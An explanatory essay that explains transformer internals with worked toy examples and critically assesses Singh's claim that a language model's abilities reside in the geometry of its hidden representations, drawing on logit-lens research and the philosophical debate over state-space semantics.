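# Whether a language model's abilities can be located in the geometry of its hidden representations, and what "emergent" should mean

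## How a language model turns hidden vectors into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation programs work by repeating this operation many times. Inside the network, the text exists only as lists of numbers. Each list fixes a point in a space, the way two numbers fix a point on a map, so researchers often describe these networks geometrically. They describe points that lie near one another, arrows that point in similar directions, and the path a text traces as it grows.

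Singh (2023), in *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space*, took this description further and argued that a model's abilities lie in the arrangement of its points and are emergent. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of the arithmetic that produces the next word from the input text. A real model does a lot of this arithmetic, but each step is simple.

### Tokens and their first vectors

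Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens match words fairly closely, while in other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

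Their running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for", which is the context, or the text the model has read and written so far. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If a random draw with those probabilities picks "all", the program appends it to the context and runs the network again. Now "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. A model of this kind produces all its text by repeating these steps, one token at a time.

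The network converts tokens to numbers using a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the token's embedding. Training adjusts these numbers, along with all the other numbers in the network (its weights), so that the model predicts its training text better. In the simplest designs, the network then adds to the embedding a second vector that marks the token's position in the text.

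A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, but its meaning depends on context. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. The network therefore has to build a vector for each position in the text that reflects the surrounding words. These hidden vectors are also called representations or activations. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden vectors at "it" are the same for both sentences, because the sentences are identical up to that point. The difference can only appear later, at "tired" or "wide".

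### Lengths, angles, maps and surfaces

Each hidden vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the representation space. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this space more narrowly, as the set of points that token sequences reach. The few geometric ideas that matter here work the same way in two or three dimensions, where we can picture them.

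A vector can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to its point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the arrow (2, 1) has length √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (2, 1) and (1, 0) have inner product 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. It also equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If one arrow has length 1, the inner product, ignoring its sign, is the length of the shadow that the other casts along it. The inner product is zero when the arrows are at right angles and negative when the angle is wider than that.

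Transformers measure similarity with the inner product, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so a larger inner product doesn't necessarily mean that two vectors are closer together. For example, the vector (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 with itself and 10 with (10, 0), which is farther away.

A linear map transforms a whole space at once, like turning, stretching or slanting a rubber sheet with a grid drawn on it. The grid lines stay straight, parallel and evenly spaced, and the origin stays fixed. The map is invertible, meaning it can be undone, unless it flattens the space in some direction. A subspace is a flat part of the space that passes through the origin, such as a line or plane in three dimensions.

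A manifold can be curved, like the surface of the Earth, which is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The surface bends as a whole, but a traveller at any spot can move in only two independent directions. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found curved structures like this in model representations of colours, years and dates. They also treat step-by-step reasoning as a smooth curve through the representation space. The smoothness is a hypothesis, since a model produces only separate points, one for each stage of the text, but their measurements depend little on it. Points for passages on the same topic lay close together, while the differences between successive points were similar for arguments with the same logical form, even across topics and languages.

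### How the layers build up a vector

A transformer consists of a stack of layers, and at each position in the text every layer adds something to a running vector:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running vector. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

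An attention head carries information from the vectors at earlier positions into the vector at the current one. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. A neuron is a unit inside the feed-forward layer. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and typically replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting number determines how much of one fixed vector the layer adds to the stream.

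An attention head applies three linear maps to the vector at each position, producing a "query", a "key" and a "value". The head takes the inner product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one, divides by a constant to keep the numbers manageable, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. It then adds up the values using these weights, and a final linear map returns the result to the size of the stream. Jurafsky and Martin show a head that, at "it" in the chicken sentence, puts high weights on "chicken" and "road", the two words that "it" might refer to.

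Each head works in a small part of the space. In the original 2017 transformer, the stream had 512 dimensions and each of the eight heads in a layer used 64. Two heads can add their outputs in separate subspaces without affecting each other, and Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. They also note that the stream's individual axes have no special meaning, since rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that uses it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

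The model also applies layer normalisation before the attention heads, before the feed-forward layer and once more at the top of the stack. This operation shifts and rescales a vector's entries to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. The output of the last normalisation at the last position of the text is the final hidden vector, d.

Current models do all this on a large scale. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 93 layers, 96 attention heads, a stream of 7,168 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card. Its feed-forward layers have 896 alternative versions, called "experts", and the network selects 16 of them for each token.

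Kimi K3 also departs from the plain running sum. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that each of the model's layers draws selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas a standard transformer adds them all equally. Tencent's Hy4 keeps four parallel streams, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The running sum therefore describes the standard design well but only approximates some recent models. This matters little for Singh's argument, because Singh treats everything between the input tokens and d as one function and remarks that older kinds of network could fill the same role.

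### From the final vector to the next token

The running vector mostly represents the current token in the early layers and the next token in the late layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured this change in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They extracted predictions from intermediate vectors in two ways. The first treats the vector as if it were final, which in two of the largest models recovered almost nothing until the last layers. The second corrects the vector beforehand, using a linear map and a shift trained separately for each layer. With this correction, the full model's top token already ranked first in a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 at about 20% of positions after layer 1.

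Early vectors therefore carry information about the next token, in directions that the final readout misses. It is unclear how impressive the 20% is. Elhage and colleagues observe that even a transformer with no layers can learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"), and a trained correction applied to an early layer may recover little more than these pairings.

Lombardo and colleagues also tracked the subspace on which each correction acts most strongly, and used the angles between neighbouring layers' subspaces to divide the network into three phases. Candidate tokens appear in roughly the first fifth of the layers. The next three fifths narrow them down, and the last fifth turns the result towards the direction needed for the readout. Deeper models had a longer middle phase, while the other two phases grew little. In all three phases, each layer's contribution was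 nearly perpendicular to the vector it was added to, so the layers mostly added new directions rather than just lengthening the existing vector.

The model has a table of token vectors (or "unembeddings"), one for each vocabulary item. In many models, this is the same table that supplied the embeddings at the start. The inner product of d with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total so that they sum to 1.

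The decoding procedure is the rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Settings such as temperature adjust the probabilities before the draw. The chosen token is added to the context, and the network computes a new d. Singh calls the sequence of final hidden vectors the decoding walk.

### A model small enough to work by hand

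An example with two dimensions and three tokens shows how the readout works. Let the token vectors be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), so A points right, B points up, and C points down and to the left. Suppose some context produces the final hidden vector d = (2, 1).

| Token | Inner product with d | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.727 |
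| B = (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.268 |
| C = (−1, −1) | 2×(−1) + 1×(−1) | −3 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The fourth column adds up to 10.157. Dividing each entry in that column by this total gives the probability for its row; for A, 7.389 / 10.157 ≈ 0.727. Greedy decoding picks A. Sampling picks A about 73 times in 100 and C about once in 200.

The angles agree with the table. The arrow d lies about 27 degrees from A, 63 degrees from B and 162 degrees from C, so it points almost directly away from C, the least likely token. A has a higher logit than B whenever the first entry of d is larger than the second, and a higher logit than C whenever twice the first entry plus the second is positive. Together with the same comparison for B and C, these conditions divide the sheet into three wedges that meet at the origin, one for each token that can have the highest logit. The direction of d determines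 which wedge it falls in and, for a given direction, its length determines how far the top token leads, because doubling d doubles every logit and so doubles the gaps between them. Softmax probability ratios depend only on these gaps, so A is e^(2−1), or about 2.7, times as probable as B, regardless of C's logit.

The three logits in this model always sum to zero because the three token vectors do, so no choice of d can raise all three logits at once. Real models have a milder version of this constraint. Kimi K3, for example, computes some 160,000 logits from 7,168 numbers.

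The toy model has no layers, so we have to supply each final vector d by hand. Suppose the draw gives A, and the longer context leads to d = (0, 2). The logits are now 0, 2 and −2, and the probabilities are about 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016, so B is the most likely next token. The points (2, 1) and (0, 2) are the first two steps of a decoding walk. The toy model also leaves out normalisation, because in two dimensions that step would send almost every vector to one of two points.

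### Two questions about abilities

Predicting tokens can amount to answering questions, as Jurafsky and Martin explain with an example. If the context contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added to the context, to "Darwin". An ability is something a model can do reliably, which here means answering correctly across many authors, books and ways of asking, rather than once in a single run.

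Such an ability could reside in the arrangement of all the vectors the model can produce, in the weights that produce them, or in the few heads or neurons that contribute most to it. The decoding procedure is arguably a candidate too, since the model produces no text without it. What the word "emergent" tells us about the ability is a separate question. Some writers use it for a property that a whole has but none of its parts has alone, and others for a sudden jump in test scores as models grow. A network could easily meet one of these definitions and not the other.

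## The argument that abilities lie in the arrangement of the whole space

Singh's argument grew out of an attempt to understand how a model graded short answers with about 80% accuracy. Singh was developing the model as a scientist at Turnitin, an education software company. In a 2024 interview with TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, Singh recalled that studying attention patterns and weights gave little insight, and that treating the layers as operations on points in a single space was more useful. The resulting paper is a preprint and, by Singh's account, never appeared at a conference. Readers can still check most of the argument because it rests on the arithmetic of the previous section rather than on data.

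### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. All layers work in one shared space, which also contains the token vectors.
2. The network as a whole is a function, f, that composes a context into a single vector. If w₁ to wₜ are the embeddings of the first t tokens, the final hidden vector is dₜ = f(w₁, …, wₜ).
3. The position of this vector relative to the token vectors fixes the next-token probabilities: Pₜ = softmax(dₜ·v₁, …, dₜ·vₙ), where v₁ to vₙ are the token vectors and each dot stands for an inner product.
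4. The decoding procedure picks the next token from these probabilities, for example by sampling (wₜ₊₁ ~ Pₜ), and the network computes the next vector from the longer context. Given a fixed decoding procedure, the arrangement of the vectors therefore defines the decoding walks.
5. Every ability the model expresses is the result of such walks.

Singh concludes that the arrangement embodies the model's knowledge, intelligence and skills, and that specific neurons or layers do not.

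Much of this is hard to dispute. A language model maps each context to one vector, and the inner products with that vector fix the next-token probabilities. If an ability is something that shows up in the text a model writes, it must also show up in the walks. With sampling, the arrangement fixes only how probable each walk is, which is enough for the argument.

Singh defines the "arrangement" as the placement of all the vectors the model can produce, together with the token vectors. Taken literally, this is a set of points, which doesn't determine any walks. In the toy model of the previous section, the walk went from (2, 1) to (0, 2) after the model wrote A, but someone who knew only that both points were in the set couldn't tell which came next. Singh notes that the walk depends on the whole text so far and not just on the current point. The argument therefore works only if the arrangement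 includes a record of which context leads to which point, so that is the better reading.

Singh names three factors that determine the arrangement:

- the capacity of the space, which grows with its number of dimensions, D
- the arrangement of the token embeddings, which the model learns in training
- the composition function f, which the architecture and the weights define

On this view, the question of how much knowledge fits into a model's parameters becomes one of how many abilities fit into a space. But the argument has a gap. The weights define f and include the token vectors, so they determine the walks just as completely as the arrangement does. If abilities lie in whatever determines the walks, they lie in the weights too. To conclude that abilities lie in the arrangement and not in the components, Singh needs a reason to prefer one complete description over the other.

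### Whether all layers share one space

Singh argues that a transformer's operations would make no sense without a shared space. Every layer adds its output to the running vector, and every attention layer sums the outputs of its heads. Adding two lists of numbers entry by entry seems to require that each entry mean the same thing in both lists, since a price in dollars plus a price in euros isn't a price in either. When one table supplies both the embeddings and the token vectors, the readout also compares the final vector directly with the input embeddings. In some models, such as Google's T5, one stack of layers (the encoder) reads the input and another (the decoder) writes the output, and every decoder layer also draws on the encoder's final vectors.

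Singh also reports that in a T5 encoder, the vector for the token "000" stayed close to that token's embedding through every layer. In the decoder, the vector moved from near the start token to near the predicted token.

The shared table is the weaker of the two main reasons for a shared space. Many models keep separate tables, including the Pythia family, which researchers often use to study how language models work. Singh says in a footnote that this makes no material difference. That is correct for the next-token probabilities, because they depend only on the table at the top. But a model with separate tables never compares its final vector with its input embeddings, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Even a shared table ties together only the two ends of the network, and the layers in between could still use other coordinates.

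A small change to the toy model shows that the argument from addition also fails, although it looks stronger. Suppose the vector before the last layer is h = (−2, −1), and the last layer adds −2 times whatever vector it receives. It adds (4, 2), which gives the same final vector as before, d = (2, 1), so A has a probability of 0.727. The addition is coherent, but reading h directly with the token vectors gives logits of −2, −1 and 3, so C, the least likely token in the real output, appears to have a probability of about 0.98. The last layer reverses every vector it receives, so each direction before that layer means the opposite of what it means afterwards.

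The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would preserve all the information but make the intermediate vectors unreadable. Elhage and colleagues also discussed such rotations, and *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checks numerically that they make no difference once the weights compensate for them. Normalisation is the only obstacle to such a rotation.

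According to nostalgebraist, real models tend not to do this for two reasons. A network can very easily learn a layer that adds nothing, which leaves the coordinates unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Singh argues that the space must be shared, but these reasons only support expecting it to be mostly shared, and how far it is shared in a given model has to be measured.

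The logit lens, introduced in *interpreting GPT*, does this by treating an intermediate vector as though it were final, like the first of Lombardo and colleagues' two readouts. It worked surprisingly well on a 48-layer version of GPT-2. After "model with 175", for instance, the top guess in the middle layers was "million", which was sensible, though the text continued with "billion". The token that the model eventually ranked first was usually already ranked high halfway through the layers.

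In GPT-2, however, the first layer's output resembled the final prediction more than it resembled the input. After that layer the input tokens mostly ranked low, though often still in the hundreds or thousands among some 50,000 tokens. In Singh's T5 encoder, the vector stayed near its starting point. The difference isn't surprising, since GPT-2 has to turn each input token into a prediction of the next one.

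Other models were much harder to read. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often just the input token. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, where bits measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. By the same measure, the average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

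Their remedy, the tuned lens, is the kind of layer-by-layer correction that Lombardo and colleagues later applied to newer models:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Here A is the linear map and b the shift. In the toy model, the right correction is to reverse the sign of h, which gives back (2, 1). Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to reproduce the model's own final probabilities rather than the correct next word, so that training would not reward the correction for learning more than the model had. The corrected predictions were consistently better and much less biased. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with little added error. The added error was larger between layers whose vectors had less similar statistics (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and added error). The coordinates therefore seem to drift gradually across layers, with neighbouring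 layers nearly sharing a space and distant ones less so.

Early layers may be hard to read for another reason. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens's output as highly informative in the last third of a network and often gibberish in the early layers, where a vector may hold information about word position in directions at right angles to the token vectors. If so, the layers could share the same coordinates, and the early vectors would contain little for the lens to read. The success of the tuned lens doesn't rule this out, because a trained correction can do some of the predicting itself.

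The Jacobian lens, a more recent method, doesn't require training a decoder. It measures how a small change in an intermediate vector alters the final vectors, averages this effect over many texts, and uses the average to convert the intermediate vector to the final coordinates. In the toy model, moving h to the right moves d to the left by the same amount, so the method would find the reversal of sign. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains, the logit lens assumes the same coordinates at every depth, while the Jacobian lens accounts for what the later layers do on average. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of that paper's core claims on the model Qwen 3.6 27B. It summarises the methodological claim as saying that both lenses find the intermediate variables in a model's processing, but the Jacobian lens does so better. If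 so, the layers share coordinates closely enough for the logit lens to find something, but a correction is still needed.

The network's design matters too. Most current transformers normalise a copy of the running vector before each operation and leave the original unchanged. Some older designs normalise the running vector itself after every addition, which changes it at each layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, had to extend the logit lens to handle this. It describes the shared coordinates as an assumption that residual connections make possible.

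Singh extends the argument to recurrent networks, which process text by updating a stored state instead of looking back with attention. The evidence favours this extension. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) found that the logit lens and the tuned lens can also extract a sequence of predictions from the layers of recurrent language models. These models also have a running vector that each layer adds to.

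Singh also concludes from the shared space that all layers operate at the same level of abstraction, contrary to the usual view that higher layers represent more abstract things. This wouldn't follow even if the coordinates never drifted. A space with thousands of dimensions can represent spelling in some directions and subject matter in others, and a network could fill in the spelling early and the subject matter late. Research on what the layers do also counts against Singh's conclusion. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites earlier work that found four phases across several families of models. The early layers assemble tokens into larger units, the next ones build up features, later ones combine these into candidate predictions, and the last ones suppress whatever is irrelevant.

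The premise that all layers share one space is therefore only roughly true, and less so for some models than for others. But the rest of Singh's argument barely depends on it. The walks depend on the final hidden vectors and the token vectors, which must share a space because the model takes their inner products. Singh could drop the intermediate vectors from the definition of the arrangement, and the arrangement would still define the walks.

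### Whether a model can learn from its context

Language models often handle a new case much better when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Singh maintains that no learning takes place because, as Singh put it in the interview with TrueFoundry, "Your weights are not changing." Instead, different contexts compose into different vectors, which lead to different paths through the space. On this account, further training reshapes the paths, while a prompt only selects one of them.

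One of Singh's examples comes from the grading task, where the prompt contained a question, a scoring guide, six graded answers and a seventh answer for the model to grade. A map of the similarities between the tokens' vectors showed these sections clearly. Singh explains that the markers between sections produced light bands because they were only weakly similar to everything else, and the answers produced dark squares because they consisted of numbers and brackets, which were similar to one another. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model had recognised the format.

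This is a good reason not to conclude much from the map. The clearest version of the map used the token embeddings, which are the same in every context, so it could show only the format of the text. For the same reason, it can't show that the later layers fail to detect the pattern.

If learning means changing the weights, Singh is right, because the weights stay the same while a model reads and writes. Geometry is not necessary to show this. But a procedure that never changes can still learn in another sense. For example, a short program might read pairs of numbers, average the ratio of the second number to the first, and multiply a new number by that average. Given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by 4, it returns 12, and given (1, 5) and (2, 10), followed by 4, it returns 20. As Singh would say, different inputs have produced different outputs. But the program has also estimated a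 rule from examples and applied it to a new case, which is what many people mean by learning.

Dai et al. and von Oswald et al. argued that a simplified form of attention amounts to gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that developers use to train networks. If so, a network with fixed weights could run a small training procedure on the examples in its prompt. Singh objects that the result holds only for the simplified form, and that it is unclear what error the procedure would be reducing. These are fair criticisms of the evidence for one mechanism, but they don't rule out all mechanisms of this sort.

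There is some evidence of what the examples do inside the network. In *Opening AI's Black Box*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Eric Todd of Northeastern University discussed "function vectors", patterns of activity across attention heads in several layers that seem to make in-context learning possible by encoding the task. This is compatible with Singh's account, since the heads are part of the function that composes the context into a vector. "Learning" can then refer to a temporary state that the examples produce, which affects how the model treats the next case.

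Most of the dispute is therefore about what a word means. The rest is about whether a model uses the examples to pick out a task it already mastered in training or to work out a rule that is new to it. Singh's argument can't settle this, because the paths would be "fixed" in both cases. A fixed function already assigns an output to every possible prompt, including prompts no one has written yet.

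### Singh's test of whether vectors represent concepts

The paper's experiments concern a separate idea, which Singh calls semantic space theory. Under this theory, the vectors stand for concepts, which combine into larger concepts as words combine into sentences. If this were right, a model should be able to work with one vector for a whole passage about as well as with the passage's separate tokens.

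Singh tried this on 14 pretrained models, 11 with a single stack and three with an encoder and a decoder. The benchmark was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best of four endings for a short passage. Singh tested the models with and without five solved examples in the context.

In the first test, Singh divided the context into segments, such as sentences or whole examples, ran each segment through the model and averaged the resulting vectors. For single-stack models, the average gave more weight to later tokens, whose vectors reflect more of the segment. Singh then gave the model these averages in place of the context's tokens, added the tokens of each ending, and took the ending with the highest probability as the model's choice. The second test averaged the context into one vector and each ending into another, then chose the ending whose vector had the largest inner product with the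 context's, without running the model again on the averages.

Singh reported each score as a percentage of what the same model achieves with the ordinary text. If averaging cost nothing, the score would be 100%. No model reached this in the first test. The best single-stack model was GPT-Neo 1.3B, for which Singh also searched through many other ways of dividing and averaging the text:

| Test of GPT-Neo 1.3B | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
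|---|---|---|
| First test, standard averaging | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| First test, best method found | 84.5% | 84.9% |
| Second test, best method found | 82.6% | 80.5% |

The models with an encoder did worse in the first test, with best scores of about 80% without examples and 73.8% with five. In the second test they did much better than the others, scoring up to 96%. Singh suggests that a separate encoder, which produces a vector for each part of the input, may explain this.

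These percentages are less impressive than they look, because random guessing among four endings is right 25% of the time. If a model scores 40% on the ordinary text, guessing would score 62.5% on Singh's scale. A score of 85% on that scale would mean 34% correct answers, which preserves 9 of the 15 percentage points by which the model normally beats guessing. A score of 96% would preserve about 13 of the 15. For a model that normally scores 80%, guessing would score only 31% on Singh's scale. A model may also reject some endings because they are implausible in any context. Running the first test with an unrelated passage in place of the context would show how much of the score comes from this.

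A smaller problem is that picking the best of many results usually makes a method look somewhat better than it is. Singh tried about 1,200 combinations in the first test and more than 6,000 in the second, and the best one was different for each model. In the first test, though, the search improved GPT-Neo's scores by less than three points.

The first test also bears indirectly on the shared space. In single-stack models, it takes averaged vectors from the top of the network and feeds them in at the bottom. If the two ends used unrelated coordinates, these averages should have been useless as input, so GPT-Neo's result is weak evidence that the coordinates are related. GPT-Neo is also one of the families where the logit lens failed on the middle layers. Both results would fit if the coordinates drifted in the middle of the network and returned by the end.

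Singh calls the theory "clearly not proven" but considers the scores high enough to take seriously. Singh also says that transformers may largely map sequences of tokens to tokens rather than concepts to concepts. The argument about the arrangement doesn't depend on whether the theory is right, because the positions of the vectors would define the same walks even if no vector stood for a concept.

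## Whether the arrangement explains behaviour or only restates it

Whether abilities lie in the arrangement depends on whether it includes labels showing which text leads to which point. Singh's definition leaves them out, and Singh suggests "shape" as another name for the arrangement. A more generous reading includes the labels, since the decoding walks depend on them.

Singh's argument needs the arrangement to explain the model's behaviour, and it doesn't on either reading. The unlabelled arrangement doesn't determine what the model can do, and the labelled one only restates its behaviour. Singh doesn't discuss this dilemma, and the philosophers who came closest to it were mostly arguing about meaning rather than abilities.

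### The same points with opposite answers

In the toy model, let the token A = (1, 0) stand for "Paris", B = (0, 1) for "Rome" and C = (−1, −1) for "Madrid". Suppose the model sends a question about France to (2, 1) and a question about Italy to (1, 2). A second model has the same token vectors but sends the France question to (1, 2) and the Italy question to (2, 1).

| Context | Vector in the first model | Top token | Vector in the second model | Top token |
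|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | (2, 1) | Paris, 0.727 | (1, 2) | Rome, 0.727 |
| The capital of Italy is | (1, 2) | Rome, 0.727 | (2, 1) | Paris, 0.727 |

Both models have the same set of vectors, and therefore the same lengths, angles and distances. With greedy decoding, one model gets both capitals right and the other gets both wrong. The ability to name capitals therefore can't be a property of the set.

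The number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of contexts. Ten contexts can be matched to ten different vectors in 3,628,800 ways, and the vectors form the same shape in all of them. The token vectors need labels too, because swapping the words that belong to A and B would also turn right answers into wrong ones.

### What the labels add

Attaching the labels solves this problem. If we know which vector belongs to each context and which token belongs to each token vector, we can work out every next-token probability and, given a decoding procedure, the probability of every walk.

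But a list that pairs every context with its vector is the function f from Singh's second premise, since a function is a set of input-output pairs. Together with the token vectors, f determines the model's next-token probabilities for every text. Saying that the arrangement defines the walks then means only that the model's response to each text determines how it responds to each text, which is true of any program.

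A list of every product a pocket calculator displays, such as 56 for 7 × 8, doesn't explain why the calculator can multiply. The list is complete and correct, but it only restates that the calculator multiplies, and a list for a faulty calculator would be just as complete.

The vectors add little to such a list. Singh describes a trained model as a graph of predetermined paths with fixed probabilities, in which the context places the model at one node. We could draw this graph without the vectors, using texts as the nodes and putting probabilities on the arrows. Models with different vectors can also have the same graph, for example when they are linearly equivalent.

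No one could use the full list to make predictions either. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵² possible contexts of just ten tokens. We have to run the network to find the vector for a new context, and that also gives us the output. The weights specify the same function in a file that anyone can download.

### Why the current point doesn't determine the next one

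In the decoding walk, a model's current position doesn't determine its next one, though talk of paths through a space suggests that it does. In the toy model, two different contexts might both lead to (2, 1), after which the model writes A. One of the longer contexts could then lead to (0, 2), where B is the most likely token, and the other to (−1, −1), where C has a probability of about 0.91.

Two different texts probably rarely produce exactly the same hidden vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, but near-matches are easy to imagine. If two users ask for stories, one about a submarine and one about a dragon, and both stories begin "Once upon a", the final hidden vectors may be almost the same, because "time" comes next in both. The stories can still diverge afterwards, because the attention heads also use the vectors at earlier positions, which carry information about the submarine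 or the dragon.

Singh calls the walk "non-Markovian" for this reason. In a Markovian walk, the current position alone would determine the probabilities for the next step. But Singh also suggests that if the inputs could vary continuously, "curvature" would be a better term than "organization", because curvature would determine the trajectories. The curvature at a point can't determine where a trajectory goes next if two texts can pass through that point and then diverge.

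We could make the walk Markovian by defining the model's current state as the hidden vectors at every layer and position. In a plain transformer with 93 layers and 7,168 dimensions, this state would contain about 667 million numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens, and it would grow with every token. This is a valid description of the model, but it isn't a walk through the space where Singh places the abilities.

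### Comparing shapes across networks

Philosophers were debating a similar proposal long before Singh's paper. In state-space semantics, developed by Paul Churchland, a concept is a point, region or trajectory in the space of a network's activations, and its meaning depends on where it lies relative to other concepts. In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Churchland imagines a network that sorts photographs of faces into four families. Each family's typical activation pattern is one corner of an irregular solid. Another network has the same concepts if its four points form the same solid, even if its neurons and connections are different.

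Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can be compared only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. Churchland would then need to explain when two dimensions have the same meaning, which is the kind of problem his theory was supposed to solve.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare the distances between points without matching the dimensions. They feed the same inputs to both networks, measure the distance between every pair of hidden vectors within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. If three inputs produce points at distances 3, 4 and 5 in a two-dimensional network, and at distances 6, 8 and 10 in a three-dimensional one, the correlation is 1. Churchland's measure, which compares the lengths directly, would give 0.67 because the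 second triangle is twice as large.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted colour samples into five categories. Among networks that received their inputs in the same format, the average correlation between networks with different numbers of hidden units (from 3 to 10) was 0.934. The evidence was weaker for networks with different input formats. Three formats gave correlations above 0.8, but these formats already resembled one another before training. In the second experiment, two very different formats gave only about 0.3, which they attributed mostly to shorter training.

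Laakso and Cottrell's method overcomes the objection about dimensions but doesn't solve Singh's problem. They acknowledge that it relies on labels, since we have to know which input produced each point. Even with labels, it can miss a difference in abilities. Suppose both toy models send "The capital of Spain is" to (−1, −1) and answer "Madrid". In both, the points for France and Italy are 1.41 apart, and each is 3.61 from the point for Spain. The correlation is therefore 1, although one model gets all three capitals right and the other only one.

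This happens because the swap reflects the hidden vectors in a diagonal line, and the method is designed to ignore reflections. The token vectors don't move, but the method doesn't use them. This is reasonable for Laakso and Cottrell's purpose, since both models separate the three countries equally well. To explain abilities, we also need to know where the hidden vectors lie relative to whatever reads them.

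Researchers still compare networks by the distances between their hidden representations, though Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that this can lead to wrong inferences about mechanisms. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity, with no agreement on what it means for two systems to be alike.

Churchland later tried to do without the labels. Evan Tiffany had complained that identifying points by the inputs that caused them looked like cheating in a theory that was supposed to rely only on what is inside the network. Churchland proposed lining up the longest edges of the two unlabelled solids and rotating one until the corners coincide. If the solids are identical and irregular, only one alignment works, so we can tell which points correspond from the shape alone. Symmetrical solids allow several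 alignments, but Churchland considers them very unlikely in large networks.

The toy models have this kind of symmetry, but when we remove it, they still match perfectly even though they give opposite answers. If we move the point (1, 2) to (1, 3), where B is still the top token, the whole figure becomes irregular and only one alignment works. That alignment matches (2, 1) in one model with (2, 1) in the other, although the question about France produces that point in one model and the question about Italy produces it in the other.

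Churchland could accept this result, because on this theory a concept can have a meaning without being correctly connected to the world. The second model would have the right concepts attached to the wrong inputs. That may be a sensible view of meaning, but the ability to answer questions about France includes the connection between the questions and the answers, so a model lacks the ability when that connection is wrong.

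Churchland also holds that the connections between neurons, not the arrangement, store everything a creature has learned, and that these connections determine the structure of the activation space. On this account, a trained brain is a finite specification of a potentially endless list of input-output pairs. In a language model, the weights play the role of the connections between neurons. State-space semantics therefore gives Singh no reason to locate abilities in the arrangement rather than in the weights.

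In reply to Churchland's earlier work, Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, raised two further objections that apply here. One is that a pattern of activity that makes an animal flee when it occurs in a small brain may do something else, or nothing, when the same neurons are part of a larger brain. The effect of a vector's position likewise depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Singh can meet this objection for the final hidden vectors, because the arrangement includes the token vectors used to read them out. For vectors in earlier layers, we would also have to know what the later layers do.

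They also object that a theory that describes concepts by their positions along basic dimensions does not explain how those dimensions are related, so the more dimensions it assumes, the less it explains. If every concept gets its own dimension, the theory only restates each concept. The labelled arrangement has a similar defect because it has a separate entry for every text. A geometric account explains more when it derives many facts about the model's behaviour from a few facts about the space.

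### Newman's objection to structure alone

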